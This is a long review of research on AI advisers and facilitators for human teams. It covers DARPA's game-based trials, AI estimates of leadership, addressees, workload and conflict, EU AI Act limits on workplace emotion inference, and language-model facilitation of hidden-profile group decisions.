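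The human adviser's failure makes the AI's results harder to interpret. Perhaps no adviser could help much in 17 minutes by giving advice only about teamwork. But a comparison of 14 teams with 15 could only have detected a large effect. Scores averaged about 560 points, with a standard deviation of about 155. With one mission per team, the difference between the two averages would have to exceed about 110 points, a fifth of a typical score, to be statistically significant. The trial would probably have missed a 10% improvement from either a human or an AI adviser.

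Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, looked for subtler effects in what the players said. Their software identified recurring themes in the transcripts of 222 missions and sorted the missions into eight groups with similar mixtures of themes. It didn't use the scores, but the groups' average scores ranged from 421 to 635 points. The researchers then split each mission into ten parts to follow how teams moved between groups.

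The last column of the table is the percentage of messages after which a team moved to a higher-scoring group, minus the percentage after which it moved to a lower-scoring one.

| Adviser | Missions in the top three groups | Missions in the bottom three groups | Moves up minus moves down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 5 | – |
| Human | 9 | 8 | +5.5 |
| University of Southern California | 9 | 13 | +12.5 |
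| Charles River Analytics | 15 | 11 | −0.4 |
| University of Arizona | 11 | 10 | −1.4 |
| DOLL/MIT | 12 | 10 | −1.7 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 13 | 7 | −1.8 |
| SIFT | 12 | 11 | −1.9 |

Teams without an adviser appeared to perform best, but Jalal-Kamali and colleagues say this is because stronger teams ended up without one. Their evidence is not conclusive, because they judged the teams' quality by what players said during the missions, when the advisers were already active. The skill tests that Pynadath and colleagues mention are better evidence, at least for the claim that the Southern California adviser was paired with weaker teams.

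The same imbalance makes that adviser's +12.5 less impressive, since weak teams have more room to move up. The score is also based on only 80 messages, with 26 moves up and 16 down. Two of the adviser's builders, Pynadath and Gurney, also co-wrote this analysis.

Teams with a human adviser moved between groups in much the same way as teams without an adviser, but the pattern was significantly different with each of the six AI advisers. This suggests that the AI changed how teams talked, although some of the difference could again come from which teams it advised. For five of the six AI advisers, moves up and down nearly cancelled out, so there is little sign that the changes were improvements.

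### Which teams benefited?

The average effect could be near zero because the advisers helped some teams and harmed others. To check, Bendell and colleagues sorted players by two kinds of potential before the missions. Taskwork potential covered sense of direction, gaming experience and skill in a short Minecraft test. Teamwork potential covered reading emotions from pictures of eyes, being confident with others and liking group work. Players counted as high in either kind if they scored above the median on at least two of its three measures. The researchers then gave each team the profile that most of its members had.

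Bendell and colleagues (2024) then compared teams that were high on both kinds of potential with teams that were low on both. The type of adviser had no significant overall effect on their scores, but its effect depended on the teams' potential. Low-potential teams scored better with an AI adviser than with none, and improved about as much as they did with a human adviser. High-potential teams may have done worse with an AI. Teams without an adviser lost more time to players getting trapped in unstable rooms.

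This would make sense if weak teams need basic reminders that only distract strong ones. But the comparison included only 53 teams. If the 15 teams without an adviser were spread across the profiles like the rest, the comparison included about seven of them, three or four per profile, so one unusually bad mission could change the result. In the fourth study, by contrast, high-potential teams seemed to benefit most. Profiles like these are not yet a sound basis for deciding which teams should get an adviser.

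### Encouragement and information

The six AI advisers sent very different messages. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the messages by purpose in *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* and found that 30% were encouragement. Another 14% told players what they or a teammate seemed to think or need, such as "it seems you need some help to rescue a critical victim". Only 3% mainly gave useful information, such as how many stabilised victims were waiting for transport.

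Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, compared the mix of messages each team received with its results in the second mission. The correlations are calculated separately for each adviser's teams:

| Kind of message | Adviser | Result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | Charles River Analytics | Mission score | −.56 |
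| Encouragement | University of Southern California | Critical victims rescued | −.61 |
| Sharing information | Charles River Analytics | Mission score | .54 |
| Updates on the mission | University of Southern California | Mission score | .57 |
| Advice on using one's role | SIFT | Mission score | .68 |

The most common encouragement was "Keep going! Do your best teamwork". Players trapped under rubble could easily find this irritating. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* likewise reports that messages meant only to motivate were associated with worse performance, and getting facts to the right person at the right time with better performance.

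However, these correlations are weak evidence. Each comes from about 14 teams, and Bendell and colleagues tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, so some are probably flukes. They also measured each kind of message as a share of all messages, so a team with a higher share of encouragement necessarily had a lower share of something else. The two correlations for Charles River Analytics could therefore partly reflect the same pattern.

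The advisers were also reacting to how the teams were doing. Teams that got more of the Southern California adviser's messages about markers placed fewer markers (a correlation of −.60). The reminders may have discouraged people from placing markers, but an adviser would also send more reminders to teams that weren't using them. The same doubt applies to a finding by Williams and colleagues that teams scored lower when they got more messages about what players seemed to think or need (−.29). An adviser has more reason to write "it seems you need some help" to a player who is struggling. The correlation also nearly disappears (−.08) when these messages are measured as a share of all the messages a team got.

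A better test would have each adviser choose its messages as usual but withhold a random half of them. Comparing what happened after sent and withheld messages would show what effect the messages had.

### Bomb disposal

For the fourth study, the programme changed the task to see whether the advisers could help with a different job. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes missions in which three players search for bombs and disarm them with red, green and blue tools. Each player can carry only two colours. If a bomb needs all three in sequence, a player who starts alone has 15 seconds to get help before it explodes. Some bombs are linked and must be disarmed in a certain order.

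Teams had ten minutes in the field but could stop the clock by returning to a shop, where they could plan for as long as they liked. These visits let the advisers send messages without interrupting urgent work. Only two advisers took part this time, ATLAS from Carnegie Mellon and RITA from DOLL and MIT. Their messages appeared as text, and players could answer only by choosing from a few ready-made replies.

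Bendell and colleagues analysed 1,095 missions and report no clear benefit to performance from the AI advisers over what they would expect from people alone. High-potential teams seemed to respond best to suggestions about dividing the work, but the researchers did not set out to test this. The study is also smaller than the number of missions suggests, because only 276 people took part and one of them played 131 times.

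The advisers could not remember players from earlier missions, so they could give an experienced team the same simple tips as beginners. Teams on their second to tenth mission together scored about 72 points lower than teams on their first, and about 116 points lower than teams that had played together more than ten times. Bendell and colleagues suggest that some players used early missions to experiment, which an adviser might mistake for bad teamwork.

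### What a good rating means

After each mission, players rated their team and their adviser. Bendell and colleagues expected success to raise both ratings. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits the link between a team's potential and the players' ratings into an indirect part, through the team's score, and a direct part.

Taskwork potential affected how people rated their teamwork mostly through the score, which accounted for 0.295 of the total effect of 0.443, or 67%. For ratings of how trustworthy the adviser was, the score accounted for 0.076 of a total effect of 0.578, or 13%. Across all four questions about the adviser, this share ranged from 0.3% to 14%, and the score explained at most an additional 1.3% of the variation in the answers. Bendell and colleagues (2025) conclude that a team's performance had no notable effect on what its members thought of their adviser.

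So a developer could not use these ratings to tell which advisers had high-scoring teams. The ratings depended more on who gave them, as teams with high teamwork or taskwork potential liked their advisers better. A company that compared two advisers by satisfaction could easily pick the one that happened to get the more capable teams. In the rescue study, teams with high teamwork but low taskwork potential found their AI adviser the most reasonable, yet had the lowest scores.

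The ratings are not necessarily wrong, though. A team can get excellent advice and still lose, or win while ignoring bad advice, so a fair rating of an adviser may not match the team's score. Researchers would have to measure how much the advice helped and compare that with the ratings to find out whether players can recognise good advice. A high rating for teamwork isn't enough either, since the Southern California adviser's teams had the best collective effort and the worst scores. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because people will probably mute an adviser they dislike, but it can't replace a comparison with similar teams that had no adviser.

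### How far the game resembles real work

These trials tested working AI systems on people, whereas in many studies of human–AI teams a person secretly plays the AI. The tasks also required players to coordinate. But the players were mostly young men who had met online, and they faced little consequence for failing. In the bomb-disposal study, 233 of the 276 players were male and the average age was 20.

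Strangers may be the easiest people to help with general advice, because they have no habits of working together. An experienced surgical team already knows who should speak up, and its silences are harder to interpret. The rescue game also had fixed roles, which the adviser knew. In an office, someone may be a designer in one meeting and a project manager in the next, and colleagues have old disagreements and differences in rank. The 17-minute missions don't show whether an AI could handle these complications.

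The game also gave the AI unusually good data, including where each player was, what was on each screen and when each task was finished. Collecting even part of this in a hospital or an office would take cameras, microphones and a lot of guesswork. If the advisers struggled with nearly complete records, better sensors alone are unlikely to make such systems useful.

How much an AI can learn from a team's conversation also varies with the task. When Jalal-Kamali and colleagues applied their method to other data, differences in what teams said accounted for 44% of the variation in scores in bomb disposal, 19% in the rescue missions and 15% in a logic puzzle. In the rescue missions, the method could predict a team's final group from the first tenth of the transcript 47% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the largest group. Predicting this early would leave an adviser time to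 intervene, but it would still need a way to decide what to say.

The advisers' limited language is the most dated part of the trials, because current language models can explain a suggestion and answer a question about it, which ATLAS and RITA could not. Those abilities might fix the generic encouragement, but timing was also a problem. Adam Fouse of Aptima, which helped to run the evaluation, told Arizona State University that the AI's ability to provide the right information at the right time was "a bit limited". More recent language models also tended to speak too early in the group conversations that Wang and colleagues studied, so even well-worded advice could still come at the wrong time.

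## How well can AI read roles, workload and conflict in a group?

An AI adviser has to read the team correctly as well as time its advice well. DARPA's advisers used estimates of who was emerging as a leader and which players had too many open requests, based mostly on data from a game log. In an ordinary meeting, an AI has to infer these things from voices, faces and text. To test it, researchers also need a correct answer to compare with the AI's, and for roles, workload and conflict that answer usually depends on somebody's opinion.

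### Who leads and who is being spoken to

An emergent leader is someone the others come to follow without a formal appointment, and a dominant member is one who controls the conversation. Early systems relied on simple counts. In 2006, Rienks and Heylen proposed inferring dominance from how often and in what order people spoke, according to *Human Capital Visualization using Speech Amount during Meetings* (2025).

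*Boosting Team Modeling through Tempo-Relational Representation Learning* (De Luca, Varni and Passerini, 2025) uses recordings of 39 teams of three or four people who ranked objects by how useful they would be for surviving extreme weather. The system takes 88 measurements of each speaker's voice, such as pitch and loudness, but does not use the words. It treats each speaking turn as a link from the speaker to everyone else. A neural network combines these links with changes over time to score each member's leadership.

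In 86% of cases in one set of recordings and 75% in the other, the system picked the person whom outside raters had scored highest. Guessing would be right in 25–33% of cases, but an older method that ignored both the links and the order of events reached 80% and 70%. The 86% comes from only 12 teams, so the six-point lead amounts to less than one team. Those teams also had an appointed leader, which may have made the choice easier. The system's advantage was clearer for dominance, where it cut the average squared error by 26% and 21%.

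If the raters judged leadership partly by who talked most, a system trained on their scores will learn to do the same. It could match their scores well and still overlook a quiet engineer whose one remark decides the issue.

Uneven speaking time is also normal. *Collaboration Signatures* (2026) measures it with the effective number of speakers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each person's share of the talking. If four people speak for 55%, 25%, 10% and 10% of the time, the result is 1/(0.55² + 0.25² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 2.6. The median across the study's meetings was also about 2.6, and the median number of speakers was four. An AI that flagged this level of inequality would flag about half of those meetings.

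Speaking time also doesn't show whom a person is talking to. "Can you finish this by Friday?" may be meant for one colleague or for the whole room, and an AI that guesses wrong will assign the work to the wrong person. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction in Meetings* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models identify the addressee in recordings of four-person design meetings in English. The table gives the results, as percentages, for two meetings that people also judged.

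| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is being addressed (accuracy) | 66.6 | 61.4 | 28.4 |
| Whether the speaker will change (accuracy) | 75.0 | 69.8 | 64.6 |
| Who will speak next (F1) | 60.1 | 57.7 | 25.0 |

The baseline gives the same answer every time in the first two tasks and guesses at random in the third. The people were not native English speakers, so native speakers might have done better. Across all ten meetings, Gemini identified the addressee 55.7% of the time. Always answering "the group" would have been right 47.6% of the time, and a support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, was right 56.4% of the time.

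Gemini seemed to make little use of the video. Its accuracy in identifying who was being addressed in the two meetings fell only from 61.4% to 59.6% without sound and pictures, but to 38.3% without the earlier conversation. When Fukuda and colleagues added labels showing where the speaker was looking, accuracy rose to 64.1%, although the video already contained that information. Newer models may be better at this, but *BEARING* (November 2026) still found accuracy of about 50–60% with every method tested. Knowing the direction a voice comes from helps identify who is speaking, but not whether the remark is for one person or everyone.

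Results from one language or type of meeting may not carry over to another. In *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025), GPT-4o had trouble identifying the addressee in three-person Japanese conversations. Fukuda and colleagues point out that the model, the type of discussion and the amount of earlier conversation also differed from their own test, so language may not be the cause. Developers may also work mostly with English. In *Leveraging Dual-Process Theory for Multimodal Multiparty Turn-Taking Prediction*, Patamia, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds when one speaker takes over from another. They estimate that English made up 99% of the speech in their development recordings but 57% in their test recordings.

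High scores can also be nearly meaningless. In *TeamLLM* (2026), a method that predicted the last pattern of conversation would repeat got an F1 of 0.984, because 99.76% of the pairs of people were talking. On a measure that corrects for this imbalance, it scored −0.008, no better than chance.

### How loaded is each person?

Workload is how much of a person's capacity a task takes up, so the same job can overload a trainee and barely occupy an expert. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading human–computer interaction conference, used it.

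After a task, people rate their mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. Each rating becomes a score from 0 to 100, and a high score for performance means they think they did badly. *Relationship between the level of mental fatigue induced by a prolonged cognitive task and the degree of balance disturbance* (2026) describes the weighted version, in which people also compare all fifteen pairs of scales and choose the scale in each pair that better reflects the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they choose it.

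Suppose a nurse gives these ratings:

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The weighted score is (400 + 280 + 180 + 80 + 50 + 0)/15 = 66. Many researchers skip the weights and use the plain average, which here is 52. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites work showing that the two scores are often highly correlated, so skipping the weights may do little harm within one study. It also cites the criticism that a single total hides its parts. This matters because the parts can need different remedies. A later deadline would relieve time pressure but not frustration with a colleague.

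A team average hides even more. Five people who each score 51 have the same average as five who score 35, 40, 40, 45 and 95. The first team can probably carry on, but the second has one member close to the limit. If that member is the anaesthetist, the surgeon's spare capacity won't help much. An AI should track the highest score and who has it. It should also compare people with their own usual scores, since the same workload may score 70 for one person and 50 for another.

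The questionnaire comes too late to help during the task, and stopping to fill it in would add to the workload. Sensors can estimate workload continuously. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but their size varies a lot between people, so *Physiological Measures of the Mental Workload in Users of a Lower Limb Exosuit* (2025) uses the percentage change from each person's baseline. A pupil of 4.4 mm is 10% above a baseline of 4 mm but 12% below a baseline of 5 mm. Even with a baseline, sensor readings can change for reasons other than mental effort. Brighter light shrinks the pupil, and climbing stairs raises the heart rate.

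The accuracy of such estimates is hard to judge because nobody can observe workload directly. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), people wore an eye tracker, motion sensors and other devices while they did tasks that simulated supervising a team of robots. The researchers varied how often new tasks arrived and took the "true" workload from software that models how demanding each task is. Matching those values therefore shows that a system can estimate how hard the job should have been, but not necessarily how hard a particular supervisor found it.

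Behavioural signs of overload, such as slower replies and unanswered requests, don't require anyone to wear a device, and they show the effects that matter to teammates. But they may appear late, since people can often keep up for a while by trying harder. Someone who has lost interest will also show the same signs. A widened pupil together with many unanswered requests would be better evidence of overload than either alone.

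*Synthetic TLX* proposes using simulated people to forecast the questionnaire scores before a task begins. A manager could then divide the work differently in advance, but the forecast couldn't account for unexpected events during the task, such as an alarm.

### From disagreement to hostility

If the designer and the manager disagree about whether to order the prototype this week, they have a task conflict. It becomes personal if the manager calls the designer careless with money. Task conflict can improve a decision, so an AI that tries to calm every disagreement could make the team's decisions worse.

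Wording gives some clues about conflict. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) studied tense moments in online debates. When its system predicted that the tension would last, the next reply more often contained phrases like "people like you". When it predicted that the tension would pass, people more often softened their claims or discussed what a word meant. However, the same remark can be a joke between friends and an insult from a boss, so *Words Like Knives* (2025) tested models both with and without a description of the speakers' relationship.

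Some systems classify what people have already said. *Assessing the feasibility of Large Language Models for detecting micro-behaviors in team interactions during space missions* (2025) classified remarks from simulated missions as uplifting, discouraging or neither. Generative language models found more of the rarer kinds of remark than other text classifiers did.

Forecasting is harder because the system has to give a warning before anyone has been hostile. After each comment, it estimates the probability that the conversation will end in a personal attack and raises an alarm if the estimate passes a threshold. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on debates from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. Half of the conversations ended with a comment that moderators removed as rude or hostile. Kim and colleagues then tried to improve the best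 model, Gemma2 9B, and had nine volunteers do the same task on 84 conversations.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Attacks predicted | Civil conversations with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, a model from 2019 | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma2 9B that can wait | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| People, after a practice round and one full round | 70.0% | 55.6% | 15.6% |

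People were about as accurate as the best model but gave far fewer false alarms. They were better at recognising tension that would pass. The model's estimate of tension fell right after 61% of its own alarms but only 24% of people's. Greater caution doesn't explain the difference, because people raised the alarm at a lower estimated level of tension on average.

Kim and colleagues copied this by letting the model wait. At a tense moment, it writes ten possible next replies and estimates the risk of an attack after each one. If at least eight seem calm, it delays any warning until the next real comment. This reduced false alarms by more than a fifth, but the model also missed more attacks.

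Most alarms would be false in a workplace where attacks are rare, as with the protamine warnings. If one discussion in twenty turned hostile, Gemma2 would give between eight and nine false alarms for each correct one. The version that can wait would give about seven, and people would give about five.

The models also transfer badly between communities. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, trained models to recognise what a comment does, such as agreeing or criticising, as well as its wording. On Reddit debates, where random guessing would get an F1 of 50, their best model got 65.3 after training on Reddit, 51.2 after training on discussions between Wikipedia editors, and 34.2 after training on GitHub, where programmers discuss code.

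The main problem seems to be the threshold for raising an alarm. When scored only on whether they ranked riskier conversations higher, which requires no threshold, the same three versions got 67.9, 62.5 and 57.6, all above the 50 expected by chance. A company could perhaps use a model trained elsewhere to rank its discussions, but it would need its own examples before it could trust the alarms.

*Toxicity Ahead* (2025) takes a different approach to GitHub discussions. A language model summarises how a discussion is developing, then makes a forecast from the summary. GitHub and Wikipedia are closer to teamwork than Reddit, but all these forecasts concern public, written discussions. Kim and colleagues also warn that norms about escalation differ between cultures and languages. In a team where people consider open contradiction rude, two colleagues could be in serious conflict without writing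 anything hostile.

### One quiet engineer

If a junior engineer says almost nothing while the designer and the manager settle the prototype's schedule, a system that measures speaking time will give her the same low score whatever the reason for her silence. The team's response, however, should depend on that reason.

| Why she is quiet | Further evidence | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| She is content | She approved the schedule in writing before the meeting | Leave her alone |
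| She is intimidated | She speaks freely when the manager is away | Ask for her view in private |
| She is overloaded | Her replies have slowed and requests are piling up | Take work off her, or ask later |
| She is talking elsewhere | She is messaging the supplier during the meeting | Ask her to share what she learns |

The wrong response can make things worse. If a team member is intimidated and the AI asks for her opinion in front of the manager, she may say "yes", and the AI will then record that as agreement. A private message asking how she feels adds to her workload if she is already overloaded.

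*Human Capital Visualization using Speech Amount during Meetings* treats uneven speaking as a sign of power relations and cites research showing that rank and gender affect how much people hesitate to speak in Japanese organisations. Her low score may therefore be decent evidence of her position in the company, but it reveals little about what she thinks of the schedule.

A language model that reads a team's chat might wrongly conclude that a member is content. In *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making processes?* (2026), Lim, Sato and colleagues had GPT-5 analyse the chats of 47 Japanese groups choosing a restaurant. Measured against human annotations, it scored a perfect 1.00 for listing the participants and 0.95 for naming the chosen restaurant, but only 0.41 for how agreeably each person responded to others and 0.38 for the reasons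 behind their preferences.

Most of the errors made responses seem more agreeable than people had judged them to be, which Lim and colleagues call an "optimism bias". In the groups that GPT-5 read worst, it assigned the label "agreeable" to 96% of the responses that people had judged "moderate". More capable models have since come out, but they may not be able to infer the reason behind a lukewarm "I'm okay with that" from the words alone. The AI would do better to keep all four explanations open and look for evidence that distinguishes between them.

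### Monitoring at work

The best argument for sensing these states is that the people affected may not be able to report them, for example because a nurse is too busy or an engineer is intimidated. De Luca and colleagues suggest using their system in operating rooms, where poor coordination or leadership can lead to errors. It could provide live feedback or inform a discussion afterwards, but they haven't tested it there.

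Such a system can also show its output to the people it observes instead of their boss. Tran and colleagues describe ConvoWizard, which shows people in an online discussion how likely the conversation is to turn hostile and whether the reply they are drafting would raise the tension. Kim and colleagues report that 62% of its users in an earlier study said false alarms were a common problem.

A mistaken reading is more serious if it goes to a manager. Kim and colleagues warn that unnecessary interventions could disrupt legitimate disagreement and suppress minority views. Monitoring may also change what it measures. People can talk more just to raise their score if they know that software scores their speaking time, and they may stop objecting if they know it looks for conflict.

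EU law forbids some of this monitoring. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned selling or using AI systems to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Another firm, Freshfields, lists facial expressions, typing patterns and body movements as examples of such data.

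The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban in Article 5(1)(f) but are not binding. The law firm CMS notes that, under the guidelines, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text. An employer may therefore use AI to look for conflict in typed messages without breaching the ban, although data protection law still applies. Using AI to infer anger from the rhythm of a person's typing would probably breach it.

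Estimating workload from text falls outside the ban for the same reason. It is less clear whether the ban covers estimates from sensors. The guidelines exclude physical states such as fatigue and pain, and mental effort seems closer to fatigue than to anger. But frustration is one of the six NASA-TLX scales, and a system that predicted it from heart rate would arguably be inferring an emotion. The safety exception might cover such a system in an operating room but is unlikely to cover one in a budget meeting.

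According to Freshfields, the Commission reads the ban as also covering AI that infers intentions. This could affect an AI coach that infers what a nurse is about to do from her movements, unless the coach qualifies as a safety measure.

The ban depends on the kind of data a system uses, not on how accurate it is. An employer in the EU could therefore have a model like GPT-5 judge from the team's chat whether the quiet engineer agrees with the schedule, even though GPT-5 made this kind of judgement badly in the restaurant chats.

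## Can a language model help a group use what its members know separately?

An AI that can get the quiet engineer to share what she knows doesn't need to guess what she thinks of the schedule. She may be the only person who has heard that the supplier closes for two weeks in August, and the designer and the manager can't plan around that until she mentions it. Researchers have tested whether a language model can bring out such facts by acting as a facilitator, who guides the discussion without supplying the answer. In one large experiment, groups shared more information but made no better decisions. In another, the proportion of groups that agreed on the right choice rose from a third to more than half.

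### Why groups miss the best option

Both experiments used hidden profile tasks, like the art-theft puzzle in which Westby and Riedl's teams had to pool their private clues. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, illustrate the difficulty with an example in which three people must choose between A and B. Seven facts favour A and four equally convincing facts favour B. Everyone knows all four facts for B but only one for A. Each person also knows two more facts for A that the others don't. Each therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B, although the group's combined facts clearly favour A.

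Discussion may not correct this, because a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to all three then has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to one person. On average, the group would hear about 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, so even perfectly open-minded people would hear slightly more in favour of the worse option. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, which biases the discussion further.

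Stasser and Titus tested this with groups of four students choosing a candidate for student president. The best candidate was chosen by 83% of groups when everyone had all the information, but by only 18% when each member knew just two of that candidate's eight strong points, even though the researchers had warned everyone that others might have different information. In one version, most members initially preferred the same weaker candidate, and his support rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Across the experiment, 47 groups had a single front-runner before the discussion, and 43 of them chose that candidate.

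Some groups barely discuss the facts. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment on choosing an airline pilot in which one group stated their preferences, found that they agreed and decided without mentioning a single fact. The order of discussion can also matter a lot. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which 40% of groups that exchanged facts before preferences succeeded, compared with 7% of those that exchanged preferences first.

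Sharing the facts is still not enough, because people judge new facts in light of their first preference. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged everything they knew. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, likewise found that groups sometimes miss the best option even when nothing goes wrong in the discussion. A good facilitator would therefore have to get people to reconsider their first preference as well as share what they know.

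### Choosing a city

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,475 people online and formed 281 groups of five decision makers. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each city had ten facts, which counted as +1 for an advantage, −1 for a disadvantage and 0 if neutral.

| Information | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
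|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| What any one member saw | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Eldoron was the best choice, but Myloria looked best to every member. Only one person knew about Eldoron's easy public transport, for example, and only one knew that visitors find Myloria's layout confusing.

Some groups had no facilitator, and others saw a single message at the start that encouraged them to share what they knew. In a third set, a sixth recruit acted as facilitator, and in the rest, OpenAI's GPT-4o did. GPT-4o posted a message about every 90 seconds and replied when someone addressed it. The human and AI facilitators had the same main instructions, which were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep a tally of pros and cons. Neither received any facts about the cities.

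| Facilitation | Every member added a new fact | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human one. The human facilitators and the opening message produced no significant increase. GPT-4o probably did better because it addressed particular members more often, in 68% of its messages compared with 25% for the human facilitators. The most talkative members shared no more than before, so the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have added nothing.

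The decisions did not improve. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, and with 70 groups in each condition, the results are consistent with any effect of GPT-4o from a 23 percentage point drop in the success rate to a 6 point rise. This is fairly good evidence against a large benefit in this task.

The extra facts hardly changed which city the discussion favoured (63% against 60%), perhaps because GPT-4o led groups to cover all three cities more evenly, including the weaker ones. Most of the GPT-4o groups whose discussion favoured Eldoron still chose another city. Alsobay and colleagues estimated how strongly groups' choices followed the facts they had mentioned, across all conditions. A point for Myloria shifted the odds between the two cities nearly twice as much as a point for Eldoron. Under their model, a group whose discussion gave Eldoron 4 points, Myloria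 3 and Cragnio none would still be nearly twice as likely to choose Myloria as Eldoron. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if people held on to their first preference.

Some groups may also have had good reasons to reject Eldoron. The scoring counts every fact equally, but a group might reasonably care more about nightlife than about comfortable breezes. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues checked for this by giving some groups all the information about the pilots, and all 19 of those groups chose the right one. Alsobay and colleagues had no such groups, so nobody knows how many fully informed groups would have chosen Eldoron.

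Participants rated GPT-4o above the human facilitators for drawing out information and summarising it, but they also found it more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the humans, and one participant felt that it had "singled me out". As in DARPA's trials, participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to their results. People in all four conditions believed they had done well, although most groups had not chosen the best city.

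### Choosing a professor

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three strangers chose a professor from three candidates. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten things, such as publications and teaching. Participants knew that the right choice was the candidate rated exceptional most often. Everyone saw the same four ratings per candidate, and each person saw two more that the others did not. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each person could see.

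| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Whole group | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, each member had a private facilitator whose messages nobody else could see. The remaining groups had one facilitator that wrote to everyone. Both kinds of facilitator used one call to GPT-5 to decide whether to speak and another to write the message.

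The software checked the chat every ten seconds. If someone had written something new, GPT-5 scored three possible messages from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment:

- **A summary** scored higher when people were discussing several things at once or asking what they had covered.
- **A nudge** scored higher when someone had said nothing for eight to ten lines, or had made only vague remarks.
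- **A devil's-advocate message**, which argues for a rival candidate, scored higher when the group was agreeing quickly and nobody had objected.

GPT-5 had instructions to lower the scores early in the discussion and soon after a similar message. If the highest-scoring kind of message scored above 70, GPT-5 wrote one in fewer than 75 words. The software then checked the chat again. If anyone had written in the meantime, it discarded the message and started over.

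Suppose persons 1 and 3 have agreed on candidate A after a dozen messages and person 2 has been silent. GPT-5 might score a summary at 40, a nudge at 85 and a devil's-advocate message at 75, so the facilitator would invite person 2 to contribute. If person 2 wrote something before the invitation appeared, GPT-5 would score all three again, and the devil's-advocate message might score highest. This is a practical way to let people solve a problem themselves before the AI steps in. However, the threshold of 70 came from the scoring guide and some pilot conversations, not from evidence that messages scoring above 70 help.

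The facilitator did not know the candidates' ratings or the right answer, but it had two advantages over GPT-4o in the city task. One was that the instructions for its public version listed the subjects each person had private information about, so it could ask person 1 about teaching. In effect, the researchers had given it the group's transactive memory. Nicholson and colleagues list clarifying who knows what as one of the few methods that had improved both information sharing and decisions.

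The other advantage was the format of the summaries, which counted each candidate's exceptional ratings. Under the rule that participants had learned, a complete count identifies the best candidate. The facilitator could only count ratings that people had mentioned, but it did the arithmetic for them, and at least 98% of participants with a facilitator received a summary. The format probably helped, since *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* reports that people working alone were also more likely to find the best option after they had listed and organised all the information.

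### More agreement or better choices?

After the discussion, each person voted separately, and a group succeeded only if all three members chose candidate A. Córdova and colleagues report the number of successes and the odds of a unanimous vote. The other counts in the table follow from these.

| Groups | No facilitator | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose A | 15 (32.6%) | 26 (56.5%) | 26 (56.5%) |
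| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 46 | 46 | 46 |

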